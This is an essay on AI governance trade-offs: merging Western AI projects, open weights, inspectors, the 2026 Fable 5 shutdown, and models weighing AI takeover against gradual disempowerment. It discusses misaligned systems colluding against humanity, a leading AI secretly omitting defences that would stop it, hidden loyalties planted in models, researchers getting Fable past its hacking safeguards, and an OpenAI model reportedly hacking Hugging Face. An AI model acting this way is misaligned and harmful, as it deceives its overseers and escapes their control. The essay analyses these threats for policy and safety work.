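Pooling the West's chips might lengthen its lead over China, which would leave more time to pause at the most dangerous point. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal Western models, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically awkward to pause.

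The harm from merging is easier to predict. Competitors have the expertise to recognise misconduct and a motive to expose it. Suppose three rivals each have an independent 30% chance of discovering that the leading company has given its models a secret loyalty. The chance that at least one of them discovers it is about 66%, but after a merger there are no rivals to discover it. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best AI widely and cheaply, whereas a single project could keep it to itself. A President can also work much more closely with one project than with five.

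Rules could replace some of these checks. The project might have to let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law might forbid it to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because the project would not need to obey them to survive. Unlike a company that loses its customers when it stops selling good products, a monopoly could ignore its charter without losing anything unless somebody could enforce it.

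Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, though they stress how uncertain this is. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they acknowledge is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts it at 50% and expects a merger to reduce it substantially could accept the rest of their analysis and still want the merger.

Davidson discussed the question with Daniel Kokotajlo in July 2025. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) had reposted a critique by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin argues that people with slightly weaker AI could defend themselves against a misaligned superintelligence. Kokotajlo feared that defenders six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier while AI was improving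 fastest, but at least one of them would need aligned AI. He expected the extra work of alignment to set a company back by more than three months.

Davidson replied that a takeover would need factories, robots and other physical equipment that might take years to build, so a six-month gap seemed tolerable. If so, one careful company among several might be enough to protect everyone, which is a reason to keep the companies separate.

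Suppose four companies each have an independent 50% chance of aligning their AI. If one aligned system can defend the world against the rest, the chance of survival is 94%, because disaster would require all four companies to fail. If one misaligned system is enough to destroy the world, the chance of survival is only 6%, because all four must succeed. With a single project, it would be 50% in either case.

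However, the companies' chances are not really independent. One participant in the discussion pointed out that the companies train their AI with similar methods and data, so a problem that causes one to fail may cause the others to fail too. Lukas Finnveden of Forethought added that several misaligned systems might cooperate against humanity and share the gains. Davidson thought one of them might prefer to inform on the others, because people could offer it a reward through legal institutions they intend to keep. Finnveden agreed that such deals were worth trying, but thought there was less than a 50% chance that people would offer enough, even if the offer could prevent a takeover.

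Hadshar and Davidson suggest ways to get some of the benefits of both arrangements. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models close to its best with private companies. Or the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train any significantly more capable model. Approval seems the better compromise, because the companies would keep the engineers and computers they need to check one another. But officials could abuse the power to approve or block training.

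An international project would spread control among governments. Kokotajlo wants some form of international coordination, which he compares to the UN Security Council rather than a single dominant power. Forethought has since studied versions of an international project, including one that treats AGI as commercial infrastructure, as the Intelsat consortium treated communications satellites. But if no other project could compete with an international one, the countries with the most votes might become something close to a world government.

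### Open weights and the defenders

Buterin's case for spreading AI widely starts from the ending of *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029.

He thinks that existing ideas could make a pandemic much harder to start. Better ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid tests for infection by another factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system by a further factor of 1.5. Together they would cut spread 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this reduction would leave one or fewer new infections per case, too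 few for an epidemic to grow.

These multipliers are rough guesses, and an engineered disease could spread faster than measles. The weapon in *AI 2027* also stays hidden until a chemical spray triggers it, so nobody would quarantine unless routine genetic sequencing of the air had already found it. But Buterin's argument doesn't require every defence to work, because an AI system that already holds a powerful position has less reason to risk an attack that might partly fail.

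He is similarly optimistic about software, because developers could use the best bug-finding AI on their code before they release it. He wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them, to protect them against manipulation. Giving everyone such AI quickly is hard, but he thinks it might be enough at first to equip politicians, civil servants and programmers, who make the most important decisions.

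Buterin wants to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting down every wolf. Hunting down every attacker would require a dominant power with universal surveillance, and a misaligned AI could take over that system and use it to attack. He therefore thinks hostility to open weights is becoming riskier, since defence is least realistic when one developer is far ahead. He still wants to slow superintelligence, probably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and he doesn't support speeding up frontier AI merely because its developer publishes the weights.

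Kokotajlo agreed with much of this, including the point about open weights, and denied that building one dominant AI is the only path. His main disagreement was about the sheep. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because dressing everyone in body armour is impractical. He thinks superintelligence is similar in that people can perhaps tolerate weaker misaligned AI but must make sure that the most powerful AI is aligned.

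He also doubted that the defences would exist in time. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, nobody learns how to make AI loyal, so nobody can have a loyal assistant. Even if France made its power grid impossible to hack, it would still have to fight an army of robots built in the world's two largest economies.

The leading AI might also research the defences and secretly leave out the ones that would stop it. Davidson suggested that a company's staff could ask both the AI and human experts for the 50 most promising ideas. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the staff would have reason to suspect the AI and could retrain it. Kokotajlo replied that suspicion seldom leads to action. He said outside experts could already list ten good ways for OpenAI to prevent a concentration of power, and OpenAI would probably be doing none of them, but few people would treat that as proof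 of bad intentions. Finnveden thought a warning would work better if everyone at the company took the danger seriously. Kokotajlo agreed, since he had imagined a company where the leaders already trusted the AI and a few junior employees were worried.

Buterin seems right that stronger defences would help, and cleaner air and safer software would be worthwhile even if AI never threatened anyone. The case for open weights is weaker, because attackers can use a published model too. People already strip the safeguards from open models and share the results. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at certain chokepoints.

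Open models are also good enough to matter. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In May, US government evaluators judged one open Chinese model to be about eight months behind the frontier. In July, they found another comparable to an American model released about six months earlier.

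If governments keep a dangerous capability away from the public and an open model acquires it six months later, the restriction has delayed public access by six months. It also means that defenders who rely on open models work with capabilities six months out of date. That may be a small handicap while AI improves slowly, but it could be decisive once AI automates its own research. Open weights therefore seem to protect people best while progress is slow, when they are least likely to need protection from a superintelligence.

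Governments can reduce the conflict by controlling who gets the weights and when. Forethought suggests making the leading developer sell other developers any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would limit its lead without giving the model to everyone, although each buyer would have to protect it from theft. Developers could also give defenders a model first and publish its weights after the defenders have fixed the flaws it finds. But nobody can recall published weights, so a mistake about what a model can do would be permanent. Plan A avoids that risk by banning new advanced open models, but people then have to trust the companies and governments that control the closed ones.

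### Secrets and inspectors

AI companies and governments have good reason for secrecy. A stolen model can erase a developer's lead or give terrorists a dangerous tool, so a careful developer restricts access to its weights, research and buildings. These restrictions also keep out people who might notice that the developer is breaking its own rules. A chief executive who wants to hide a model's secret loyalty can describe every restriction as protection against Chinese spies, and often this will be partly true.

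Developers can withhold a model's weights, which an attacker needs to run it, and still tell the public what it needs to know: what the model can do, who uses it and which tests it failed. Publishing those facts helps a thief very little, although it may show which company to target. Research methods are harder to disclose safely, because an auditor may have to read the training code to find out whether somebody has tampered with a model, and the same code could help a competitor build its own. Plan A would publish the research, which is feasible only because every major developer in that scenario has accepted a limit on its pace.

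Without such a deal, inspectors could work inside the developer's secure buildings and publish their conclusions but not the code. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An outside organization, or preferably several, would need to employ the inspectors, because otherwise a company executive could hire only friendly inspectors.

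Every inspector is another person who might leak the model. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. With 1,000 employees, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%, and adding 50 inspectors would raise it only to 65%. But if AI has taken over the research and only 20 people still have access, the same 50 inspectors would raise the chance from 2% to nearly 7%. Security staff would then have a much better argument for keeping inspectors out, just when hardly any employees were left to report misconduct. A smaller group of inspectors with long appointments would lower the risk but be easier to bribe or intimidate.

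Governments have made such compromises before. For decades, the US has published the thresholds at which export rules apply to encryption and computing hardware, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes the same approach for the government's reviews of AI. Officials would announce which capabilities trigger a review but keep the test questions secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass. This would remove most of the conflict without much loss of security. The US government instead chose to keep the whole framework secret.

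### The power to switch off a model

A government needs some way to stop a dangerous model, because the model's developer may refuse to. The events of June 2026 showed how quickly the US government could do this, and how little it had to explain.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced AI. It asked officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, and it ruled out any licensing requirement. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony for that draft after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. The loudest public objection was that the order would slow American companies in the race with China. Some critics also worried that voluntary review could become compulsory licensing.

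Anthropic released its Fable 5 model a week later, along with Mythos 5, which it offered only to a limited group. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to perform hacking tasks that its safeguards were supposed to block. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

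The government and Anthropic disagree about whether this was necessary. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and accused it of not taking the problem seriously, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details in their first call and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the demonstration found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Outsiders can't fully judge the dispute because the government never publicly identified a specific threat.

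The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used a confidential letter, which can impose a new export licence requirement on a single company. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. Fable's users also receive only its answers, not its weights or source code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order on this ground.

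The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations.

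OpenAI meanwhile limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and made it widely available only after officials approved in July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, because the government now sets the standards for a model and decides who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner's think tank is on the left, but a writer for the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

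The description seems fair. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined in the autumn to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

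Secret approval is easy to abuse. Conner imagines a president who names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election, so that only one party gets the newest AI. A president could also delay one company's model to help a competitor he had invested in. Both cases are hypothetical, and the June order may have been a sincere response to a security problem. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supports government oversight of truly dangerous models, but concludes that nobody can easily tell whether this decision was about safety or was an attempt to crush a disliked company.

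The order took the models away from the public but did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using them for research, which is an odd gap in a safeguard against misaligned AI. A similar order would have left Agent-4 running inside OpenBrain. The actual order also made access less equal, because approved partners got Mythos back before ordinary customers got Fable.

Foreign customers noticed how much they depended on Washington. At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that a country able to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt its own AI companies too. National Law Review notes that businesses can avoid a US cutoff by downloading a Chinese open model, though this can carry its own legal risks. A government that uses its power unpredictably may therefore push people towards models that nobody can withdraw.

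Most of the proposed reforms would keep the power but limit how officials use it. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. The Atlantic Council article recommends that Congress publish the criteria, assign evaluation to a civilian standards body, and have a different agency enforce the result. Before suspending a model already in public use, officials would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless they had new evidence. Conner would add judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls for free-speech protections in any system that licenses weights, although courts have not settled whether weights are speech.

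These limits would have made the June order much harder to issue, and harder to use as a punishment. But the requirement of ongoing harm is too strict. It suits a public model with an unreliable safeguard, but a misaligned superintelligence might do no visible harm until it was too late to stop it. A better law would let officials act on strong evidence of a future catastrophe and have a court review that evidence within days, in private if necessary. No law can guarantee that a president will obey it, but public criteria would at least give a judge a standard for reviewing his decision.

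### Letting better judges decide

Rules that keep people in charge of important decisions can also do harm. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI could be better in all these respects. He thinks refusing to hand over control to it could be "a grave mistake", like letting a ten-year-old make a country's big decisions. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for recommending measures that could keep AI from replacing human decision-makers even once there is strong evidence that it is deeply aligned.

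The strength of that evidence matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose human officials get 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, and an aligned AI would get only 20 wrong, so delegating to it would prevent 80 mistakes. Suppose also that a secretly misaligned AI would do as much damage as 1,000 mistakes. Delegation is then worthwhile if the chance of misalignment is below about 7%. For an army, where a betrayal might do as much damage as 10 million ordinary mistakes, that chance would have to be below about 1 in 125,000. Davidson's argument could therefore justify handing over a city's planning applications long before it justified handing over the city's police.

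Even good alignment might not be enough if it were only partial. In the version of gradual disempowerment that Davidson finds most plausible, people come to accept that AI should spend some resources on its own aims, and more of the economy goes to projects that are worthless to humans. No AI system has to seize power for this to happen. But he doubts that partial alignment would last. Mostly aligned AI could help align its successors, and each generation might do this better than the last. Badly misaligned AI would sabotage that work, and the danger would then be an ordinary AI takeover. This is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that people would keep asking for better alignment after growing comfortable with what they had.

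Kulveit and colleagues have another reason to keep people involved, which is that people lose bargaining power when AI takes over their jobs, however well the AI makes decisions. An AI system can also be perfectly aligned with a small elite, so people outside that elite need to ask whose wishes the AI follows as well as how faithfully.

It can help to let the AI make daily decisions while people keep the right to take them back. A city could let AI assess planning applications, publish its reasons, and allow residents to appeal to a human panel. The council could also vote every two years on whether to renew the AI's authority, which would otherwise lapse. But the right to take back control is little use if nobody remembers how to do the work, so the council would have to keep some trained planners and give them real cases. That costs money, and a city in a hurry to make savings will probably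 cut the planners first.

The conflict is harder to remove for armed forces. Waiting for human approval can mean losing, but an AI commander whom nobody can overrule could take over the country it defends. Governments might agree to keep people in command on both sides if they could verify compliance.

### Getting there first

Leaders can also use warnings meant to prevent a concentration of power as an excuse for one. A president who believes that rivals could seize power with AI may put allies in charge of the leading companies, since their loyalty seems easier to secure than checks that would bind everyone. A president who fears a foreign takeover can order the country's developers to speed up.

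Suppose a takeover by a few people would destroy a tenth of the future's value, while a takeover by AI would destroy all of it. A coup that ended the race would then look worthwhile to anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover above 10%. But this assumes that the coup would make AI safer, and it might well do the opposite. The plotters would have to trust AI to carry out the coup, and they could hardly ask human staff to check the AI, because most staff would oppose the plan. If the AI were misaligned, the plotters would have given it an ideal opportunity to take over. A race with other countries might also continue.

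Allies are unreliable too. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union supported many dictators whose loyalty was doubtful, and an ally in control of a superintelligence would need a patron much less than those dictators did. Only one small group can win a contest for that control, so nearly all the contestants would do better under limits that applied to everyone in it.

Fear of China also weakens attempts to slow down. It helped to shorten the review period in the June order, and Hadshar and Davidson expect it to make a merged Western project less willing to pause. Buterin, by contrast, concludes from the same rivalry that if a dominant AI is itself a danger, a well-meaning researcher who joins the leading company to help it win faster may make the world less safe.

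American politicians now have a practical reason to consider how their opponents would use these powers. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and have promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Unless Congress changes the law, whoever wins the 2028 presidential election will inherit the precedent for shutting down a company's models by confidential letter.

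## Measures that help against both, and how to divide effort

Some measures avoid these trade-offs because they address a weakness that makes both failures more likely, such as a public that doesn't know what is happening. Rose Hadshar argued for starting with such measures in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit. She thinks nobody yet knows whether people are more likely to lose power through a coup, the wealth of a few AI companies or general confusion, so preparing for only one would be a mistake.

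Many remedies are narrower than they look. An audit for secret loyalties could prevent a coup, but it would do nothing about companies that openly replace their staff. It could even backfire. Hadshar imagines a well-meaning company that hides a loyalty in its models so it can disable them if a government uses them to seize power. An auditor who removed the loyalty would protect the government from the company but leave everyone else less protected from the government. Closer government oversight of AI companies could have the same effect, and software that helps citizens coordinate would help plotters too.

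### What helps in both kinds of story

Hadshar prioritizes helping people understand events, which requires information that AI companies mostly keep to themselves. In August 2026 IFP (the Institute for Progress) published 23 proposals for US policy on automated AI research, along with a list of figures that companies could disclose. The figures include how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones, how often people review the work AI does, and how the company divides its computing power between research and customers. A widening gap between internal and public models would be a warning in both kinds of story, because it may mean that research is moving too fast for anyone to check, and it gives the few people with access a private advantage.

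The law requires little of this. According to IFP, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have made OpenAI disclose that its model had hacked Hugging Face. IFP wants Congress to require reports on incidents and risk management but would leave disclosure of most of the other figures voluntary. That seems too lenient, since a company with an alarming figure has the most reason to withhold it.

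People also need to be able to make sense of the figures. Hadshar suggests using AI for fact-checking and forecasting, and wants courts, legislators and investigative journalists to have the best models. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubted that AI would distort people's picture of the world much, because most people distrust it and still get their news from established outlets. Hadshar replied that the habits of journalists and judges may matter more than those of the general public, and that journalists and judges will need AI to keep up with the amount of material AI produces. She also expects governments and large companies to have better tools than everyone else, because they have more data and computing power, so public tools would only narrow the gap.

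Information achieves little unless somebody can act on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power is not a catastrophe by itself, so any story that leads from one to the other has to explain why the usual means of correction failed. A story about competition has to explain this too. Courts, legislatures and a free press can restrain both a reckless chief executive and a market that is squeezing people out, if they can keep pace. Hadshar therefore wants legislatures and courts to have AI as good as the executive branch's, and government AI that refuses to break the law. Strengthening several institutions is safer than giving one regulator more authority, because if one goes wrong, the others can still object.

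Extra time also helps with both, because researchers can use it to work on alignment and legislatures can use it to pass laws. But extra time doesn't by itself keep people in work, as *AI 2040* shows.

### Five criteria for choosing measures

IFP selected its proposals with five criteria, which together exclude several of the side effects that make other remedies dangerous.

| Criterion | Side effect it excludes | A measure that would probably fail |
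|---|---|---|
| Target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm | Burdens on harmless work | A ban on new data centres |
| Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible | A growing gap between developers and the public | Keeping every strong model inside its developer |
| Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research proves safe | An expensive false alarm | A long halt with no conditions for ending it |
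| Avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage | Substitution by a less careful competitor | A pause by one company alone |
| Avoid creating a regulatory system that officials or companies are likely to misuse | Power concentration | A merger of all projects under one committee |

Six of the 23 proposals concern verifying how a data centre uses its chips, and these pass the test well. A meter on the power supply could help show whether the chips are training a model or running one. An inspector could rerun a small random sample of the work to check it against what the owner declared. An AI inspector could read confidential files, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. If these methods worked, competitors could restrain one another without merging, and governments would not have to read everything that passes through the data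 centre.

None of them is ready. IFP says barely 50 people in the world work on the problem, even on an optimistic count, so modest funding could make a large difference. It proposes a contest in which each team gets a small cluster of chips and signs mock agreements with the others. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that someone else had cheated.

Better defences also do well on the five criteria. IFP recommends spending $80 million a year on early warning of new diseases, and using AI to repair insecure software that many organisations share. These defences would help no matter who controlled the dangerous AI, and would let society tolerate more AI progress before it had to slow down.

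The seven proposals for extending the American lead are harder to judge. IFP thinks tighter export controls and other measures could lengthen the lead from about eight months to more than two years in the best case. American developers could then be more cautious. But they would also have a two-year advantage over the rest of the world, which is close to the exclusive access that Forethought fears. IFP's fifth criterion doesn't rule this out because it covers only new regulatory systems.

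The criteria also omit human bargaining power. IFP describes pacing as moving people and computing power out of the riskiest automated research and into safety work and wider use of AI. Wider use would spread the benefits, but it could also replace workers sooner. IFP discusses attacks that outpace defences, loss of control and power concentration, but not a slow loss of human influence across the economy. A sixth criterion could be whether a measure leaves ordinary people with something that employers and governments still need.

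### A simple model of two risks

Some worthwhile measures will fail one of these tests, so governments and donors also need a way to weigh a measure's benefit against its side effect. Suppose the probability of an AI takeover is *p* and the probability that people lose power in some other way is *q*. If the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The numbers that follow are illustrative.

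If *p* and *q* are both 20%, the chance of avoiding both risks is 0.80 × 0.80, or 64%. A merger of AI projects that cut *p* to 10% but raised *q* to 30% would lower this slightly, to 0.90 × 0.70, or 63%. But if *q* were only 2% and the merger raised it to 3%, the same cut in *p* would raise the chance of avoiding both from 78.4% to 87.3%. Two people could therefore agree about how the merger would affect the race but disagree about whether to support it, because they estimate *q* differently.

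By the same formula, reducing one risk helps more when the other is low. Cutting *p* by ten percentage points adds 9.8 points to the chance of avoiding both failures if *q* is 2%, but only 5 points if *q* is 50%, because half the time the second failure would happen anyway.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths studied this kind of problem in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025). They give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the first figure to 9% does more good than raising the second to 80%, because the chance of surviving both is then 3.6% (0.09 × 0.40) rather than 3.2% (0.04 × 0.80). In their first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three such risks. The participants mostly noticed where the money would go furthest, but they spread it too evenly and gave too little to the risks that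 humanity was least likely to survive.

Elga later agreed, in an online discussion of the results, that this matters much less when every risk is 10% or lower. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, reducing the larger risk by one percentage point helps only about 10% more than reducing the smaller one by the same amount.

Even when the risks are higher, how much a donor's money can reduce each one may matter more than which is slightly larger. Suppose the two risks are 20% and 30%, and a budget could cut either by ten points. Spending it all on the larger risk gives a 64% chance of avoiding both failures, compared with 63% for the smaller. But if the budget could cut the larger risk by only two points, spending it there would give less than 58%.

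This favours neglected problems, where the easiest opportunities are still available. Hadshar says that far fewer people work on power concentration through AI than on human extinction from AI. She thinks power concentration could be a hundredth as important and still be a competitive use of extra effort. That would require work on extinction to be far into diminishing returns, which is hard to believe while so much of alignment remains unsolved, but the claim is plausible for a smaller gap in importance.

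### Disputed probabilities

The people who have thought most about these failures disagree widely about how likely they are. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He gives no absolute figure, but this ratio implies that the chance of all humans losing power this way is at most 10%.

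Andrew Critch's estimate is far higher. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gives a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first very capable AI systems and dies out, and an additional 50% chance that people keep control at first, then gradually give it up and die out through pollution, exhausted resources or war. That leaves a 15% chance of survival. In the model, *q* is the chance of the second failure in the 65% of cases where the first does not happen, so his figures make it 0.50/0.65, or about 77%.

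The table compares three imaginary measures. One halves the risk of a takeover, one halves the other risk, and one cuts both by a quarter. The second row follows Davidson's ratio, though the percentages are not his.

| *p* and *q* | Chance of avoiding both now | Halve *p* | Halve *q* | Cut both by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 64% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 20% and 2% | 78% | 88% | 79% | 84% |
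| 35% and 77% (Critch) | 15% | 19% | 40% | 31% |

Halving the risk of a takeover is clearly the best of the three measures with Davidson's ratio, but the worst with Critch's figures. The measure that helps against both kinds of failure comes second in each case, which is a good reason to favour it when nobody can settle the probabilities. Side effects can also reverse a ranking. A measure that cut *p* by ten points and raised *q* by five would improve the odds in the second row from 78% to 84%, but with Critch's figures it would reduce them from 15% to under 14%.

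Davidson estimates the chance that people lose all their power, and Critch estimates the chance that they die out. People could lose power without dying out, so the gap is harder to explain when Critch gives the narrower outcome the higher probability. The difference seems to come from what they expect people to want. Davidson expects the people in charge to protect themselves once truthful AI warns them. Critch expects 1–10% of people to accept an economy that no longer serves humans, and to gain power by helping to build it. AI that obeyed them perfectly would make this easier.

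His evidence is informal. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of some other goal. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that they could overcome everybody else. His estimate also depends on AI progress continuing after the first dangerous period. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress. A war or a long international halt could interrupt it, so 50% seems too high, but Davidson's argument doesn't establish that the right figure is close to zero.

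In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a larger panel of 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds. The experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competition between developers would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. With practical precautions, their estimate for competition no longer exceeded 10%, but their estimate for power centralisation still did.

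This is weak evidence that ordinary precautions would leave more work to do on concentrated power than on racing. But the results don't show whether Davidson or Critch is right, because a catastrophe in this survey could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, both far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues also cite an earlier forecasting tournament in which the estimated chance of human extinction from AI this century was about 3%, compared with Critch's 85% over roughly 25 years.

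### When one failure leads to the other

The model's assumption of independence is almost certainly wrong. If each risk is 20%, the chance of avoiding both is 64% if they are independent, 80% if they always happen together, and 60% if they never do. More importantly, one failure may help cause the other.

One critic expected power concentration or ordinary misalignment rather than gradual disempowerment. One of Kulveit's co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that the problem is interesting partly because it makes an AI takeover more likely, as racing does but more generally. This is plausible because racing gives developers a reason to skip safety checks, and a loss of human influence removes the employees, officials and voters who might have insisted on them.

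Suppose there is a 50% chance that people lose most of their influence, and that the chance of a takeover is 30% if they do and 10% if they don't. The overall chance of a takeover is then 20%. A measure that halved the chance of lost influence would reduce the chance of a takeover to 15%, even if it did nothing to improve alignment, so somebody who cared only about takeover would have a reason to support it.

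Davidson is closer to this view than his low estimate suggests. He accepts that competition can make misaligned AI much harder to deal with, and he considers gradual disempowerment a useful way to think about misalignment and power concentration. His guess of ten times less likely applies only to cases where alignment succeeds but every human still loses power. It is therefore weak evidence of how much harm the same process could do on the way to a takeover or an oligarchy, and a poor measure of how much effort the process deserves.

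### Acting now or later

Davidson argues for leaving much of this work until later, partly because a slow failure would leave time to respond. If it threatened everyone, everyone would have an enormous incentive to do so. A coup or an AI takeover, by contrast, may be too late to stop by the time it becomes visible, and whoever is behind it will fight back.

A participant in the discussion of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* added that AI tools for understanding events are especially promising against slow failures, because most powerful people would oppose extinction if they agreed it was coming, and they would have years to use the tools to reach that agreement. Hadshar also sees some reason to start with the earliest problems, since only people can work on those, while AI may be able to help with later ones.

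The opposing argument is that a slow failure takes away the means of correcting it, including strikes and protests. The loss may also be hard to notice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military AI could shrink so subtly that nobody notices until people have already given up their authority.

Even people who notice may not object. Hadshar describes an America where elections continue, parties use biased AI to choose candidates, and the candidate who offers the largest payments wins. Voters are getting richer and are fairly content, while a few company heads decide foreign policy and investment. The damage might never become obvious enough to provoke the response Davidson expects.

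Both sides are partly right, because understanding improves with time while bargaining power declines. Suppose that people who act now have a 30% chance of designing a good reform and an 80% chance of getting it passed, so they succeed 24% of the time. In five years the figures might be 60% and 50%, which gives 30%. In ten years they might be 90% and 20%, which gives 18%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a short delay could be sensible even if a long one would be worse than acting now.

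Bargaining power might also rise before it falls. If AI replaces office workers first, manual workers could become more valuable for a while, and Hadshar hopes they would use this period to strengthen institutions. But nobody will know when that period is about to end.

Critch's own remedy is to build up industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment, so that rich companies have a reason to lobby for human interests. This remedy also has a deadline, as he thinks these industries need to gain enough from AI within about five years of his writing, or by 2029. When a reader asked how people could keep this influence without economic, political or military power, Critch answered that they couldn't, and that they would have to keep some economic or political power throughout.

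Effort should probably go to safeguards before open questions. Researchers can leave the question of how to run a fully automated economy until they know more about what one would look like, and AI may help them answer it. Safeguards such as voting rights, ownership and protection for people who report problems are needed now, and so is measurement. If a government doesn't start counting how many loans people review until 2035, it won't be able to find out how many they reviewed in 2026.
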